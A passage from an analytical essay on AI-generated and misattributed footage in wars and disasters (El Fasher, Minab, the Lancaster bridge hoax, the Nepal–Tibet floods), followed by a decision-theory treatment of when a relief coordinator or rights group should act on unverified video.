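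A real but miscaptioned video seems to have spread further than either. It shows a frightened woman with three children, and it had nearly 13 million views on one X account that presented it as evidence of RSF cruelty. DW's Arabic staff listened to the dialogue and concluded that the soldiers belonged to the Sudanese army and were asking her where she came from. Someone had posted the video on TikTok on 12 September, six weeks before the city fell. Other people searched Google Maps for bloodstains and found dark patches, but the images dated from March 2024.

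A more serious claim is that the RSF spread fakes on purpose. In Arab News' *Will there be justice for Darfur after the latest Sudan atrocities?* (2025), Sudanese journalist Yosra Sabir says the RSF responded to the first authentic videos by flooding the internet with AI-generated content, then used that content to claim that the documented crimes were fake. If she is right, the RSF created its own liar's dividend. The claim is plausible because flooding is a recognised strategy, but the evidence for its two parts differs.

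Sabir's account is the main evidence for the claim that the RSF produced the fakes. The fakes that fact-checkers traced came from individual creators, and several portrayed the RSF as the villain. Supporters of the group did share AI images, but the ones CIR describes celebrate the killings, showing Abu Lulu as a pilot and as a copper statue. Someone trying to persuade the world that no killings had happened would be unlikely to share such images.

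There is better evidence that people pointed to fakes to discredit the real footage. A commentary on Sudanile, a Sudanese news site, cited "fake visuals" to present reports of atrocities as Islamist propaganda. AFP reported that a presenter from the Emirati channel Sky News Arabia visited El Fasher in mid-November and afterwards condemned "disinformation campaigns" about Darfur. The RSF's position was less consistent. Its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, admitted "violations" on 29 October and promised an investigation, while its media office published clips of fighters treating prisoners well. A group that wants to deny an atrocity can point to fakes that strangers made for clicks, without making any itself.

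#### Whether faster verification would have helped

International bodies reacted quickly by their own standards. The International Criminal Court said on 3 November that it was working "intensively" on crimes in the war, and on 7 November UN experts called reports of executions credible. The UN Human Rights Council scheduled a special session for 14 November. The RSF agreed to a truce on 6 November, but there were explosions near Khartoum the next day.

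None of this got people out of the city or aid into it. The RSF had been building a raised sand barrier around El Fasher since the spring, and by early October it encircled the city. The UN estimated in late August that about 260,000 people remained inside. Five days after the takeover, Médecins Sans Frontières had counted only slightly more than 5,000 arriving in Tawila, a nearby place of refuge. A relief agency that had believed the first video immediately would still have faced the barrier and the gunmen.

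The earlier warnings did not depend on phone footage either. The UN had documented at least 1,350 civilian deaths in El Fasher between January and 20 October, and the United States had declared early in 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide. Governments with influence over the RSF or its backers had enough information to act while the city was still under siege, so verification was not the main obstacle.

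Verification still mattered somewhat. The RSF announced Abu Lulu's arrest only after the BBC and others had made him notorious, which suggests that a named, verified perpetrator can embarrass even the RSF. CIR could not confirm that the arrest was genuine or that he remained in custody. The killings went on for at least three days, so verifying the footage a day sooner might have mattered a great deal if the RSF's foreign backers had wanted to stop them.

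Investigators needed much longer to work out who was responsible. In February 2026, the Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher A Timeline of Violence Following the RSF Takeover* (2026) put the events of 26 to 28 October in order and tracked the same commanders across clips, linking senior leaders to detention sites and executions. The rights group in the village case can expect a similar gap between knowing the barrier is real and knowing who ordered it.

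The case also depended on the perpetrators wanting to show off. Sabir recalled that when the RSF controlled Jazira state in central Sudan, an internet shutdown left "no digital evidence — only testimonies". In such a place, an organisation that waits for footage to verify may wait indefinitely.

### Minab: real graves that people called AI-made

Days after the American strike on the school in Minab in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Journalists then verified it as authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). Within the same few weeks, people also believed a different image of the burials, a fake that Grok and a Gemini model wrongly told Full Fact was real.

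Iran's government has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, so many Iranians had reason to distrust a picture from its foreign minister, but this one was genuine. The source of an image affects how likely it is to be genuine but cannot prove whether it is, and a wrong guess may harm people who have nothing to do with the source. Alimardani and Rigot write that the victims had to prove that their deaths and grief were real.

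The accusation probably caused little delay. Human Rights Watch still published its report a week after the attack, and nobody needed that photograph to establish that the strike had hit a school. If the photograph had been the only image from Minab, the days of doubt would have mattered much more.

### Saeed Ismail: a person accused of being generated

Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. In May 2025 he posted a photograph of a blanket with the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" woven into it. An account on the social network Bluesky with more than 20,000 followers took the misspellings as a sign of AI. Others decided that he did not exist, and he had only himself to offer as evidence that he did.

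Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought at a market before the war. Garbled English is a common decoration on cheap textiles, but some people still did not believe him. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) reports that the technology site Gizmodo checked his identity card and held a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. The fundraising platform GoFundMe also said it had verified his campaign.

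Doubt directly caused the harm here, because anyone who believed Ismail could have given money the same day. The check was simple and probably took less than an hour, but somebody with a reputation had to be willing to do it, and Gizmodo's article did not appear until July. Ismail said people trusted his accuser because the account had a following he could not match. The accuser would not give Gizmodo a real name.

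The accuser, who withdrew the claim but remained sceptical, gave a good explanation of such mistakes. People who spend their time among images that are half synthetic may assume that half of all images are synthetic. This is the same base-rate error as in the detector calculation. A relief worker who has spent a week debunking war videos could easily make it with the village clip.

### Iran, June 2025: warnings that people did not trust

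Doubt is most dangerous when people have minutes to respond. During Israel's attacks on Iran in June 2025, Alimardani and Rigot write, parts of the Iranian public assumed that the government was exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths until they saw the consequences themselves. Many also distrusted Israel's warnings of coming strikes.

Residents had reasons to doubt the warnings. Some warnings described parts of Tehran vaguely or inaccurately, and some arrived in the middle of the night during a communications blackout. Millions of people had little or no time to leave. AI-generated emergency alerts and fake official messages circulated at the same time, so residents had to work out whether a message was a trick or a real warning of bombing. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that this distrust increased the danger from the bombardment. The effect would be hard to measure, because some people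 who stayed had never received a warning or had nowhere to go.

Expert verification could not have solved this problem in time. An agency that wants to warn people downstream of the flooded village may be sure of its facts and still fail if those people don't recognise the sender. It would have to build that recognition before the rain starts, for example through local volunteers whose voices people know.

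### Does calling real footage fake work?

WITNESS estimates that about a third of its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's cases involve denials of real events, but the estimate does not measure how often those denials succeed. The cases suggest that success depends on whom the denier needs to persuade.

Sri Lanka's government never persuaded independent experts that the footage was fake, but it kept the dispute over authenticity going for twenty months, and in that time it did not have to argue about the killings. According to Heyns, the government did not contest that the men on screen wore Sri Lankan uniforms or that the acts, if real, would be grave crimes. Cameroon's government abandoned its denial once its soldiers could be identified. Ethiopia's government moved between saying that the footage was staged and saying that social media could not count as evidence, which geolocation could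 not disprove.

Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* cites years of research showing that people are more sceptical of material they do not want to see. People who dislike the Iranian government were readier to think that the government's photograph of graves was fake. A denial may therefore work mainly by giving supporters a reason to keep their existing beliefs, and may do little to change anyone else's mind.

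The same article describes TRUE, a research project that tests whether the greater danger from deepfakes is that courts will accept fake footage or that people will dismiss real footage. The researchers are running psychological experiments on when people believe recordings made by ordinary users, and mock trials to see how jurors reason about them. In the international and national case law they reviewed, lawyers challenged such recordings in many ways but seldom suggested that AI had made them.

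Allegations of fakery made without evidence failed. In a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, one exhibit, a photograph of a Russian soldier, placed his unit near artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Russia pointed out that a second version lacked the number on a tank, and suggested that someone might have cloned the whole column of vehicles. The soldier had replaced his own profile picture with the edited version. In November 2022, the court held that indications of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the photograph.

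The court could demand evidence from the side that alleged fakery, and it had years to wait for an answer. The rights group can likewise ask the army which part of the village video was altered and what the unaltered scene looked like. But the coordinator has only until morning, and the army can decline to reply.

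## What has happened when fake or misread footage was believed?

The harm done by believing a fake depends on what people do next and how soon they discover the mistake. Railway managers in the north of England discovered theirs in about ninety minutes.

### A railway bridge in Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District. Soon afterwards, a picture spread on social media that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway lines, stopped trains from crossing and sent staff to inspect the bridge. They found no damage.

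The line was shut for about an hour and a half, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), while GDN Online reports that it reopened a couple of hours later. The 32 affected services included passenger and freight trains. Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025) describes all 32 as halted, but 1News describes them as delayed. "Delayed" is probably more accurate, because Wilkins, in *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax*, reports knock-on effects as far away as Scotland.

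A BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot and identified spots that someone might have altered. Network Rail inspected the bridge before reopening the line, so it did not need to know how the picture was made.

The rail minister, Lord Hendy, later explained the decision in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). He said Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. In such cases, staff slow or stop trains and send someone to look, while colleagues check driver reports, CCTV and sensors on the structure. He did not say which of these other checks they used that night.

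This false alarm did relatively little harm. An earthquake had just happened, so damage was plausible, and an inspector could settle the matter by looking at the bridge. Network Rail complained of needless delay, cost to the taxpayer and extra work for its crews, but gave no figure for the cost. But a hoaxer could repeat the hoax for almost no money, and Network Rail would have to respond in much the same way.

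The coordinator has no inspector near the flooded village. If she sends the boat to check whether the video is real, that trip alone will use many of the resources a false alarm would waste.

### The Nepal–Tibet floods

On the morning of 26 August 2026, a glacier collapse on the border between China and Nepal sent water, mud and debris down the valleys. The flood killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,650 missing, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *How China and Nepal are battling flood rumours online* (2026). *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) reports that the debris reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m. and that the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime.

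Fact-checkers started exposing false material the next day. The table gives dates by which they or journalists had exposed the items, though some may have been exposed earlier.

| What people said it showed | What it was | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|
| A town before and after the flood | Two images made with OpenAI's tools | 27 August |
| Bridges collapsing in a torrent | AI-generated video | 27 August |
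| A mudslide in Nepal | A 2021 landslide in Atami, Japan, with the video reversed | 27 August |
| A mudslide hitting a Nepali village | A 2025 disaster in Dharali, India | 27 August |
| The bodies of women killed by the flood | Living women pretending to be dead, in a video posted on 3 July | 28 August |
| A missile destroying a dam | AI-generated video | 28 August |
| Four missing Singaporeans | AI portraits, apparently based on blurry document scans | 1 September |
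| An elephant rescuing a man in Nepal | A video from India, posted on 9 August | 2 September |

The first four examples come from Nicholas, in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, a check by the Australian news agency AAP. By the time of that check, people had viewed the Japanese landslide more than 360,000 times with its false caption. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) showed that the video of the women was staged, and VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2026) exposed the missile clip. People kept sharing the material after it was exposed. The two images of the town were still circulating on 28 August, when Lead Stories found OpenAI's watermarks in both.

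Most of these items were easy to expose once somebody checked. The recycled clips had older copies online, and several AI images carried watermarks. Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* describes another AI video in which a man in a grey shirt briefly splits into two people. A fake without such signs would be less likely to appear in a list like this, so the speed of these checks is weak evidence of how quickly fact-checkers would catch a careful forgery.

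Nepali officials worried that such material would obstruct relief. On 28 August they asked Meta and TikTok to act faster against it, because internet providers in Nepal can block only whole websites, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Government asks Meta, TikTok to remove graphic flood content, misinformation* (2026). The Kathmandu Post's *In disaster aftermath, Nepal battles a flood of misinformation* (2026) reports that false material complicated an already chaotic situation while the authorities were still assessing the damage. Neither article shows that a fake changed a particular rescue or relief decision, and there is no well-documented case of one doing so.

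One possible reason is that many of the fakes gave rescuers nothing to act on. Rescuers already knew about the flood, and a video of a bridge collapsing somewhere in Nepal does not identify anyone who needs help. Nasz Dziennik's *Dezinformacja na temat powodzi w Nepalu zalewają sieć* (2026), a Polish report based on AFP's work, cites 7 million views for one such clip. The village video could do more operational harm even if only the coordinator saw it, because it names a place and the coordinator has a boat to send there.

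The portraits came closer to interfering with a search. A travel agency had posted blurry photographs of four missing Singaporeans, taken from scans of their travel documents. On 31 August, someone posted clearer AI-generated versions on TikTok next to real photographs of other missing people. The Straits Times reported on the post the next day, and TikTok removed it on 2 September, after more than 150,000 views (Sun, 2026, *TikTok removes AI images of Singaporeans missing in Nepal floods*).

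The husband of one of the women said that the face in the portrait did not look like his wife's and that no one who found her could identify her from it. A psychologist at the Singapore Red Cross Academy said that fake pictures can create false leads and hinder searches, but she did not describe a search where this had happened (Sun, 2026, *Nepal floods*). She acknowledged that people who share the portraits may be trying to help, and whoever made them may have been too.

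Fraud also followed the flood. Posts asked people to donate by scanning QR codes without making clear where the money would go. A security expert quoted in SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026) said that scams were rising and that individuals ran most of them. Police arrested a man who allegedly publicised a fabricated donation to promote his own account. Money sent to scammers is lost to relief efforts, but nobody has published a total.

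In response, Nepal's press council asked more than 100 accounts to remove posts, and most complied, but AFP reported that both Nepal and China also targeted genuine footage. China penalised ten people for alleged falsehoods, including some who had suggested that more people had died than the government admitted. An agency that needed eyewitness video from Tibet would have had less of it.

### Detail that no camera recorded

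Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for the police and emergency services, found traces of face morphing in the portraits. Alvin Wong of the agency told Sun that AI cannot accurately recover detail missing from a blurry picture. It predicts what might have been there, and different instructions can produce different results.

The same limit applies to the AI-sharpened satellite images that the Chinese company MizarVision published early in the 2026 Iran war. Sharpening might turn a smear beside a runway into a crater or a parked aircraft. A researcher could report damage that never happened, or miss damage that the software had smoothed away.

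It is unclear whether anyone acted on these images. A relief agency using a sharpened image to choose between two roads should look for the original first, even if it is harder to read.

### False alerts and a false airstrike

A fake emergency alert leaves people very little time to check whether it is real. Fake alerts added to the confusion and panic in Iran during the June 2025 war, according to Alimardani and Rigot, but the effect of the fake alerts is hard to separate from that of Israel's real warnings.

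Iran sent Hebrew alerts to thousands of phones in Israel telling people to avoid bomb shelters because militants planned to attack those inside, according to the New York Times journalists Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon. Ynetnews' *Fake missiles, phantom pilots and spoofed alerts* describes a text message that also told people to stay out of shelters. It was sent to tens of thousands of people under the name "OrefAlert", which resembles the Hebrew name of Israel's Home Front Command. The country's cyber directorate quickly announced that the alerts were fake.

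The number of people who obeyed the messages is unknown. Anyone who did would have been outside when a real missile arrived, so acting on the false alarm about militants would have led directly to failing to shelter from a real threat. The sender needed only a plausible name and a moment when people were frightened, not AI.

Newsrooms also made mistakes during that war. On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and within an hour a video was circulating that appeared to show a precise strike blowing its gates apart. Israel's foreign minister posted it, and Sky News and the BBC reported it immediately. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, judge the clip likely AI-made, partly because it contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. Experts in WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force reached the same conclusion.

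Journalists who believed the clip were right that Israel had bombed the prison, but it misled them about how the attack was carried out. The bombs killed people living nearby, passers-by, and relatives who had come to visit prisoners or post bail. A rights group asking whether the attack was lawful would need to know about those deaths, and the clip suggested there had been none.

Iranian state television broadcast AI images of Israeli F-35 aircraft supposedly shot down over Iran. During the internet blackout, many people had little news except from the state, which urged them to carry on as usual. A man in the Sattar Khan neighbourhood who had stayed in Tehran told WITNESS that Israel had nothing to do with people like him, days after Israeli strikes had killed a young poet and her family nearby.

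### Al-Ahli: genuine footage, wrongly read

The confusion over the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023 did not require AI. The blast hit a courtyard where displaced families were sheltering. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike and soon gave a toll of about 500. Israel blamed a failed rocket fired by the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The New York Times first led with the Palestinian account. Six days later, its editors wrote that the early coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas". A BBC correspondent had said on air that it was hard to see how the explosion could be anything but an Israeli strike, and the BBC later accepted that he had been wrong to speculate. By then, people had acted on the first reports. Crowds protested in several countries that night, and Jordan cancelled a summit at which President Biden was due to meet Arab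 leaders.

An Al Jazeera live broadcast showed a light climbing over Gaza and bursting seconds before the hospital exploded. Israeli officials presented it as the failed rocket, and the Associated Press reached a similar conclusion in its own analysis. On 24 October, the New York Times's visual investigators compared the broadcast with footage from other cameras and concluded that the light was a missile launched from Israel that had exploded about two miles from the hospital and was unrelated to the blast.

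That finding removed a piece of evidence but didn't show who was responsible, and the Times still considered a failed Palestinian rocket plausible. In November, Human Rights Watch concluded that the likely cause was a rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use, and called for a fuller investigation. It also said the health ministry's revised toll of 471 seemed high for the damage visible at the site. Forensic Architecture has disputed the failed-rocket explanation.

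A detector would have been right to clear the Al Jazeera video, and a provenance record could have correctly given its time and origin. People misread the video because they assumed that the first of two events, seconds apart, had caused the second. Viewers could make a similar mistake with the village video, which shows bodies on the bank and soldiers at a barrier. The people could have drowned upstream before the soldiers arrived, but viewers may conclude that they died because the soldiers turned them back.

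### Have fakes misled aid agencies or rights groups?

Network Rail stopped trains because of a fake, and major newsrooms broadcast a fake. It is harder to find a confirmed case of an aid agency sending help, or a human rights group accusing someone, because of AI-made footage. The lack of a well-known example is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

This may be partly because the checks work, particularly for rights groups. Amnesty International required both a location and a witness in the Mahbere Dego case, and few fakes would meet both requirements. Relief agencies often have less time, but they can ask local volunteers, the authorities and other agencies whether a place is in trouble.

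Errors may also go unreported, which seems more likely for relief agencies than for rights groups. If the coordinator's team finds a dry village, it will probably turn round and go where people need help. The team might never learn whether the video was AI-made, ten years old or from the next valley, and its agency would have little reason to announce the mistake. The Lancaster hoax, by contrast, became news because it delayed 32 trains.

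Other people can test a rights group's accusations once they are published, but a mistake can spread widely before it is corrected. This happened to Amnesty International in 1990, though the error came from testimony rather than footage. That December, it reported that Iraqi soldiers in Kuwait had taken more than 300 premature babies from their incubators and left them to die. President George H. W. Bush cited the report while making the case for war. In April 1991, after its own investigation in Kuwait, Amnesty said it had found no reliable evidence for the story.

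Fakes may also be aimed mainly at the public. The material from Nepal was mostly meant to attract views or donations, and the Evin clip fit Israel's account of its strike. Paula Dootson of Queensland University of Technology told SBS that mislabelled content is the most common kind of problematic visual response agencies deal with. If an agency has already sent a team to the wrong place because of a video, that video may well have been real footage of somewhere else.

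Nobody can yet say which explanation matters most. Agencies could find out by keeping a private record of the clips they acted on and what their teams found on arrival.

### When the agency makes the image

An organisation can damage its own credibility with AI images even if nobody is deceived. In spring 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch used AI-generated pictures to illustrate posts about police violence during Colombia's 2021 protests. One showed police dragging away a woman draped in a Colombian flag. Amnesty disclosed in the posts that it had used AI, and said it had wanted to protect protesters from being identified.

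Photojournalists objected that many real photographs of the protests existed, and that critics could use the invented ones to cast doubt on Amnesty's genuine findings. Viewers also noticed that the flag's colours were in the wrong order. Amnesty removed the pictures, saying it did not want the criticism to distract from its support for the victims.

The United Nations had a similar problem with a video containing AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in war, including the testimony of a Burundian woman. It took the video down after the Guardian asked about it in 2025.

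Some campaign images may carry less of this risk because they are plainly artificial. People shared "All Eyes on Rafah", an AI-generated picture of an imagined tent camp, more than 47 million times after an Israeli airstrike on the city in May 2024. Alimardani and Gregory call it obviously synthetic, but some analysts criticised it for showing no people or war damage.

Nobody appears to have measured how much trust or money was lost through these episodes. If the rights group in the village case had illustrated last year's appeal with an AI-generated image of a flood, the army could show that image next to the video of the barrier to cast doubt on the video.

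## When is the evidence good enough to act?

At midnight the coordinator still does not know whether the village video is real. She can probably say how likely it is to be real and roughly how bad each kind of mistake would be. She can use those judgements to work out whether to send the team, keep it at home or go on checking.

### The action threshold

Call the probability that the footage is real *p*, the loss from a false alarm *F* and the loss from a miss *M*. "Real" here means that the recording is authentic and shows this village now. If the coordinator acts, she loses *F* when the footage turns out to be fake and nothing when it is real. Her expected loss, the average over many cases like this one, is (1 − *p*)*F*. If she does nothing, her expected loss is *pM*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is smaller than *pM*, which rearranges to the action threshold:

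act if *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

She can measure the losses in any unit, because only their ratio affects the answer. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should act when the footage is more likely real than not. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should act when the probability that the footage is real is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Each loss is how much worse her decision turns out than the best one she could have made, so the fuel for a trip to a village that really is flooded does not count.

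Meteorologists have long used a version of this rule, called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. A road authority that grits the roads pays a cost *C* whether or not ice forms. If it does not grit and ice forms, it suffers a larger loss *L*. It should grit when the probability of ice exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. This is the same threshold in different notation. Gritting a dry road wastes *C*, so *F* = *C*. Leaving an icy road untreated costs *L* − *C* more than gritting it, so *M* = *L* − *C*, and *F* + *M* = *L*.

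The rule also belongs to statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s as a general way of choosing actions by their expected losses. People in other fields still use the rule. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses the cost-loss model to value six-hour forecasts of extreme rain. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about sorting cyberattack warnings, treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so it escalates any alert whose probability of being a real attack is above 0.0909.

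Thresholds this low are not necessarily reckless. Richardson lists ratios of 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.03 for protecting drying raisins, both from studies of real businesses. Someone who insists on 95% certainty before sending a boat is in effect treating a wasted trip as 19 times as bad as leaving people in a flood (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19), a ratio few relief workers would defend if they saw it written down.

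Richardson also compared yes-or-no forecasts with probability forecasts, using five-day forecasts of rain in the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecasts gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users when each applied their own threshold, although some of the gain probably came from the larger set of forecasts behind each probability.

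A verification team that reports only "verified" or "unverified" may cause a similar problem, because it in effect chooses one threshold for everybody. Giving a probability would be more useful if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about half the clips the team rates as 50% likely to be real are real.

### What waiting costs

The coordinator can also check first. Suppose a check takes *t* hours and shows for certain whether the footage is real, and each hour of delay does harm *d* if it is. Delay does no harm if the footage is fake, because nobody is waiting for her. She always makes the right choice after the check, so her expected loss from waiting is *pdt*.

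In the invented figures below, the probability is 0.5 and the check takes six hours, perhaps because a driver can look at the valley at first light.

| | Sending a team | Accusing the army |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a false alarm (*F*) | 10 | 200 |
| Loss from a miss (*M*) | 100 | 30 |
| Loss per hour of delay if real (*d*) | 3 | 1 |
| Expected loss from acting now | 0.5 × 10 = **5** | 0.5 × 200 = 100 |
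| Expected loss from doing nothing | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| Expected loss from waiting | 0.5 × 3 × 6 = 9 | 0.5 × 1 × 6 = **3** |
| Best choice | Send now | Wait |

The coordinator should send the team and the researchers should wait, although they have the same video and agree on how likely it is to be real. They differ only in the consequences they would face for a mistake, but each could easily think the other careless or timid about the evidence.

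The value of information is the best expected loss without the check minus the expected loss with it. For the accusation it is 15 − 3 = 12, so the researchers gain a good deal by waiting. For the team it is 5 − 9 = −4, because the check takes six hours and people may be stranded during that time. If the answer were free and instant, its value could not be negative, because the coordinator could ignore it.

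Once she can wait, the threshold of 0.09 no longer tells her when to send. It marks the point at which sending beats doing nothing, but checking may beat both. Sending now is better than waiting when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pdt*, which gives

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *dt*) = 10 ÷ (10 + 18) = 0.36.

If she thought the video only 20% likely to be real, the expected loss would be 8 for sending now, 20 for doing nothing and 3.6 for waiting, so she should check. For the accusation, the corresponding threshold is 200 ÷ 206, or 0.97. The formula no longer includes the loss from a miss, because waiting for a conclusive answer rules out a miss. The coordinator's choice therefore depends on how the loss from a wasted trip compares with the loss from six hours' delay.

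Her answer would change more easily than the researchers'. If a wasted trip counted as a loss of 20 points instead of 10, sending now would have an expected loss of 10, and waiting would be slightly better. Waiting would also be better if each hour of delay counted as a loss of 1.5 points instead of 3, or if the check took three hours instead of six. The researchers' figures would have to be much further off to change their answer. With a six-hour check, accusing now would be better than waiting only if a false accusation counted as a loss of less than 6 points, instead of 200.

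Six hours is optimistic for the accusation, since rights groups usually need days or weeks to document an incident. Over that much time, the loss from delay has to level off, because at one point an hour a week's delay would lose 168 points, while never accusing the army loses only 30. Perhaps 20 of those 30 points reflect what publicity could do this week for the people behind the barrier, and the other 10 reflect a record of the crime that will matter for years. A slow investigation would then lose at most 20 points if the footage is real, or 10 on average, which is still better than the average loss of 15 from silence.

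The coordinator can also look for an action between sending the whole team and waiting, such as sending two people ahead with a boat. Suppose this loses 3 points if the village is dry and 8 if it is flooded, since the full team would then arrive late. It is the best of the three choices when *p* is between about 0.23 and 0.47. At 0.3, its expected loss is 4.5, compared with 5.4 for waiting and 7 for sending everyone.

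She can also send the full team and keep checking while they drive. If a radio call could turn them round early enough to cut the loss on a wasted trip from 10 to 4, the threshold for leaving now would fall from 0.36 to 0.18. The researchers do not have this option, because they cannot take back an accusation.

### When to stop checking

In practice, answers arrive one at a time, and the person checking has to decide after each one whether to continue. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. At each point, the coordinator compares the expected loss from acting on what she knows with the expected loss from checking further, assuming she will choose sensibly later.

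Suppose she starts with *p* at 0.2 and begins the six-hour check. After an hour, a colleague matches the outline of the hills, which is four times as likely if the video is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so *p* becomes 0.5. With five hours left, the expected loss is 5 if she sends now and 7.5 if she waits for the final answer, so she should send. If the match had come after five hours, waiting the last hour would have had an expected loss of only 1.5, and she should have waited. The hours already lost do not affect the choice because no decision can recover them.

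She should also consider waiting for a check that may not settle the question. At 0.5, sending at once has an expected loss of 5, and an hour's delay has an expected loss of 1.5. If an hour of phoning has a 50% chance of reaching someone who can see the road, her expected loss from phoning first is 1.5 plus half of 5, or 4, so phoning is better. If the chance is only 20%, the loss is 5.5 and she should send at once. The break-even chance is 30%. Before each further check, she therefore needs to estimate how likely it is to settle the question. A familiar step such as a second reverse image search may well be too unlikely to settle it to justify the delay.

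*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) works through the same problem for weather. An organiser has planned an event for Saturday and can cancel cheaply on Thursday, cancel at a higher price on Friday, or go ahead and risk a large loss. To choose, the organiser needs more than the probability of rain in Thursday's forecast. They also need the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to justify cancelling, and the chance that it will be reassuring but wrong.

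The three researchers tested their rule against three simpler ones. On simulated forecasts, its average result was always at least as good. On real temperature forecasts, it did better overall, though the best of the simpler rules beat it at some settings. Forecasters can estimate from thousands of past forecasts how much Friday's forecast will differ from Thursday's. To make similar estimates, verification teams would need to start recording how often each check changes their minds.

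Wald worked on a related question, that of how many observations a tester needs before accepting one of two hypotheses. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed looking at them one at a time. For each new piece of evidence, the tester works out how many times more likely it is if the footage is real than if it is fake, and multiplies these ratios together. Call the running product Λ. The tester keeps checking as long as

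β ÷ (1 − α) < Λ < (1 − β) ÷ α,

where α is the acceptable chance of calling a fake real and β the acceptable chance of calling real footage fake. Once Λ passes the upper limit, the tester accepts the footage. Below the lower limit, the tester rejects it.

With α at 5% and β at 1%, the upper limit is about 20 and the lower about 0.01. If finding no older copy of the video multiplies the odds by 1.5, matching the hills by 4, and a report from a trader in the next village by 5, the product is 30, which is above the upper limit, so checking can stop. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

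The proof assumes two precisely defined hypotheses and ratios that the tester knows. A doubtful video could be AI-made, edited, miscaptioned or genuine, and investigators have to guess the ratios. The pieces of evidence also have to be independent, so a second copy of the video adds nothing to Λ. The useful part for an investigator is setting the limits beforehand. Amnesty International's analysts later thought they had located the Mahbere Dego killings more precisely than necessary. They might have stopped sooner if they had agreed on a limit in advance.

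### When the check can be wrong

A check that makes mistakes is worth less than a perfect one, and it can be worth nothing. The standard analysis comes from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, identifies two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. Testing makes sense only in between, where the result can change what the doctor does.

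The same algebra works for footage. As in the detector calculation, *c* is the share of real clips that a check clears and *s* the share of fakes that it catches. If the check is free and immediate, it is worth running when *p* lies between

(1 − *s*)*F* ÷ ((1 − *s*)*F* + *cM*) and *sF* ÷ (*sF* + (1 − *c*)*M*).

A detector that is right 85% of the time about both real and fake clips can change the decision to send the team only if *p*, the probability that the video is real, starts between roughly 0.02 and 0.36. It can change the decision to accuse the army only if *p* starts between roughly 0.54 and 0.97. For the village video, *p* starts at 0.5, which is outside both ranges. If the detector flags the video, *p* drops to 0.15, which is still above the coordinator's threshold of 0.09, so she would send the team anyway. If the detector clears it, *p* rises to 0.85, just below the researchers'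 threshold of 0.87, so they would stay silent anyway. Running the detector would change neither decision.

The six-hour wait makes an unreliable check even less attractive to the coordinator. The next table assumes that each group sees the result and then makes the better choice.

| Accuracy of a six-hour check | Team: loss from waiting | Team: value of information | Accusation: loss from waiting | Accusation: value of information |
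|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | 9 | −4 | 3 | 12 |
| 99% | 9.5 | −4.5 | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| 85% | 14 | −9 | 15 | 0 |

The researchers get almost the full benefit from a check that is 99% accurate and none from one that is 85% accurate, because at a starting probability of 0.5 they need an accuracy of about 90% before a favourable result would lead them to publish. Two independent checks that are each 85% accurate would be enough, since *p* would reach 0.97 if both cleared the video. This is a reason for rights groups to combine geolocation with testimony, which fail for different reasons, instead of running more software on the same file.

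The coordinator's probability does not have to be exact either. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several people's probabilities, points out that an error in a probability matters only if it changes the action taken. If one colleague thinks the video is 45% likely to be real and another thinks 80%, they can send the team without settling the difference, because both figures are above the 36% threshold. They would need to settle a disagreement between 25% and 45%.

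### How responders treat unverified reports

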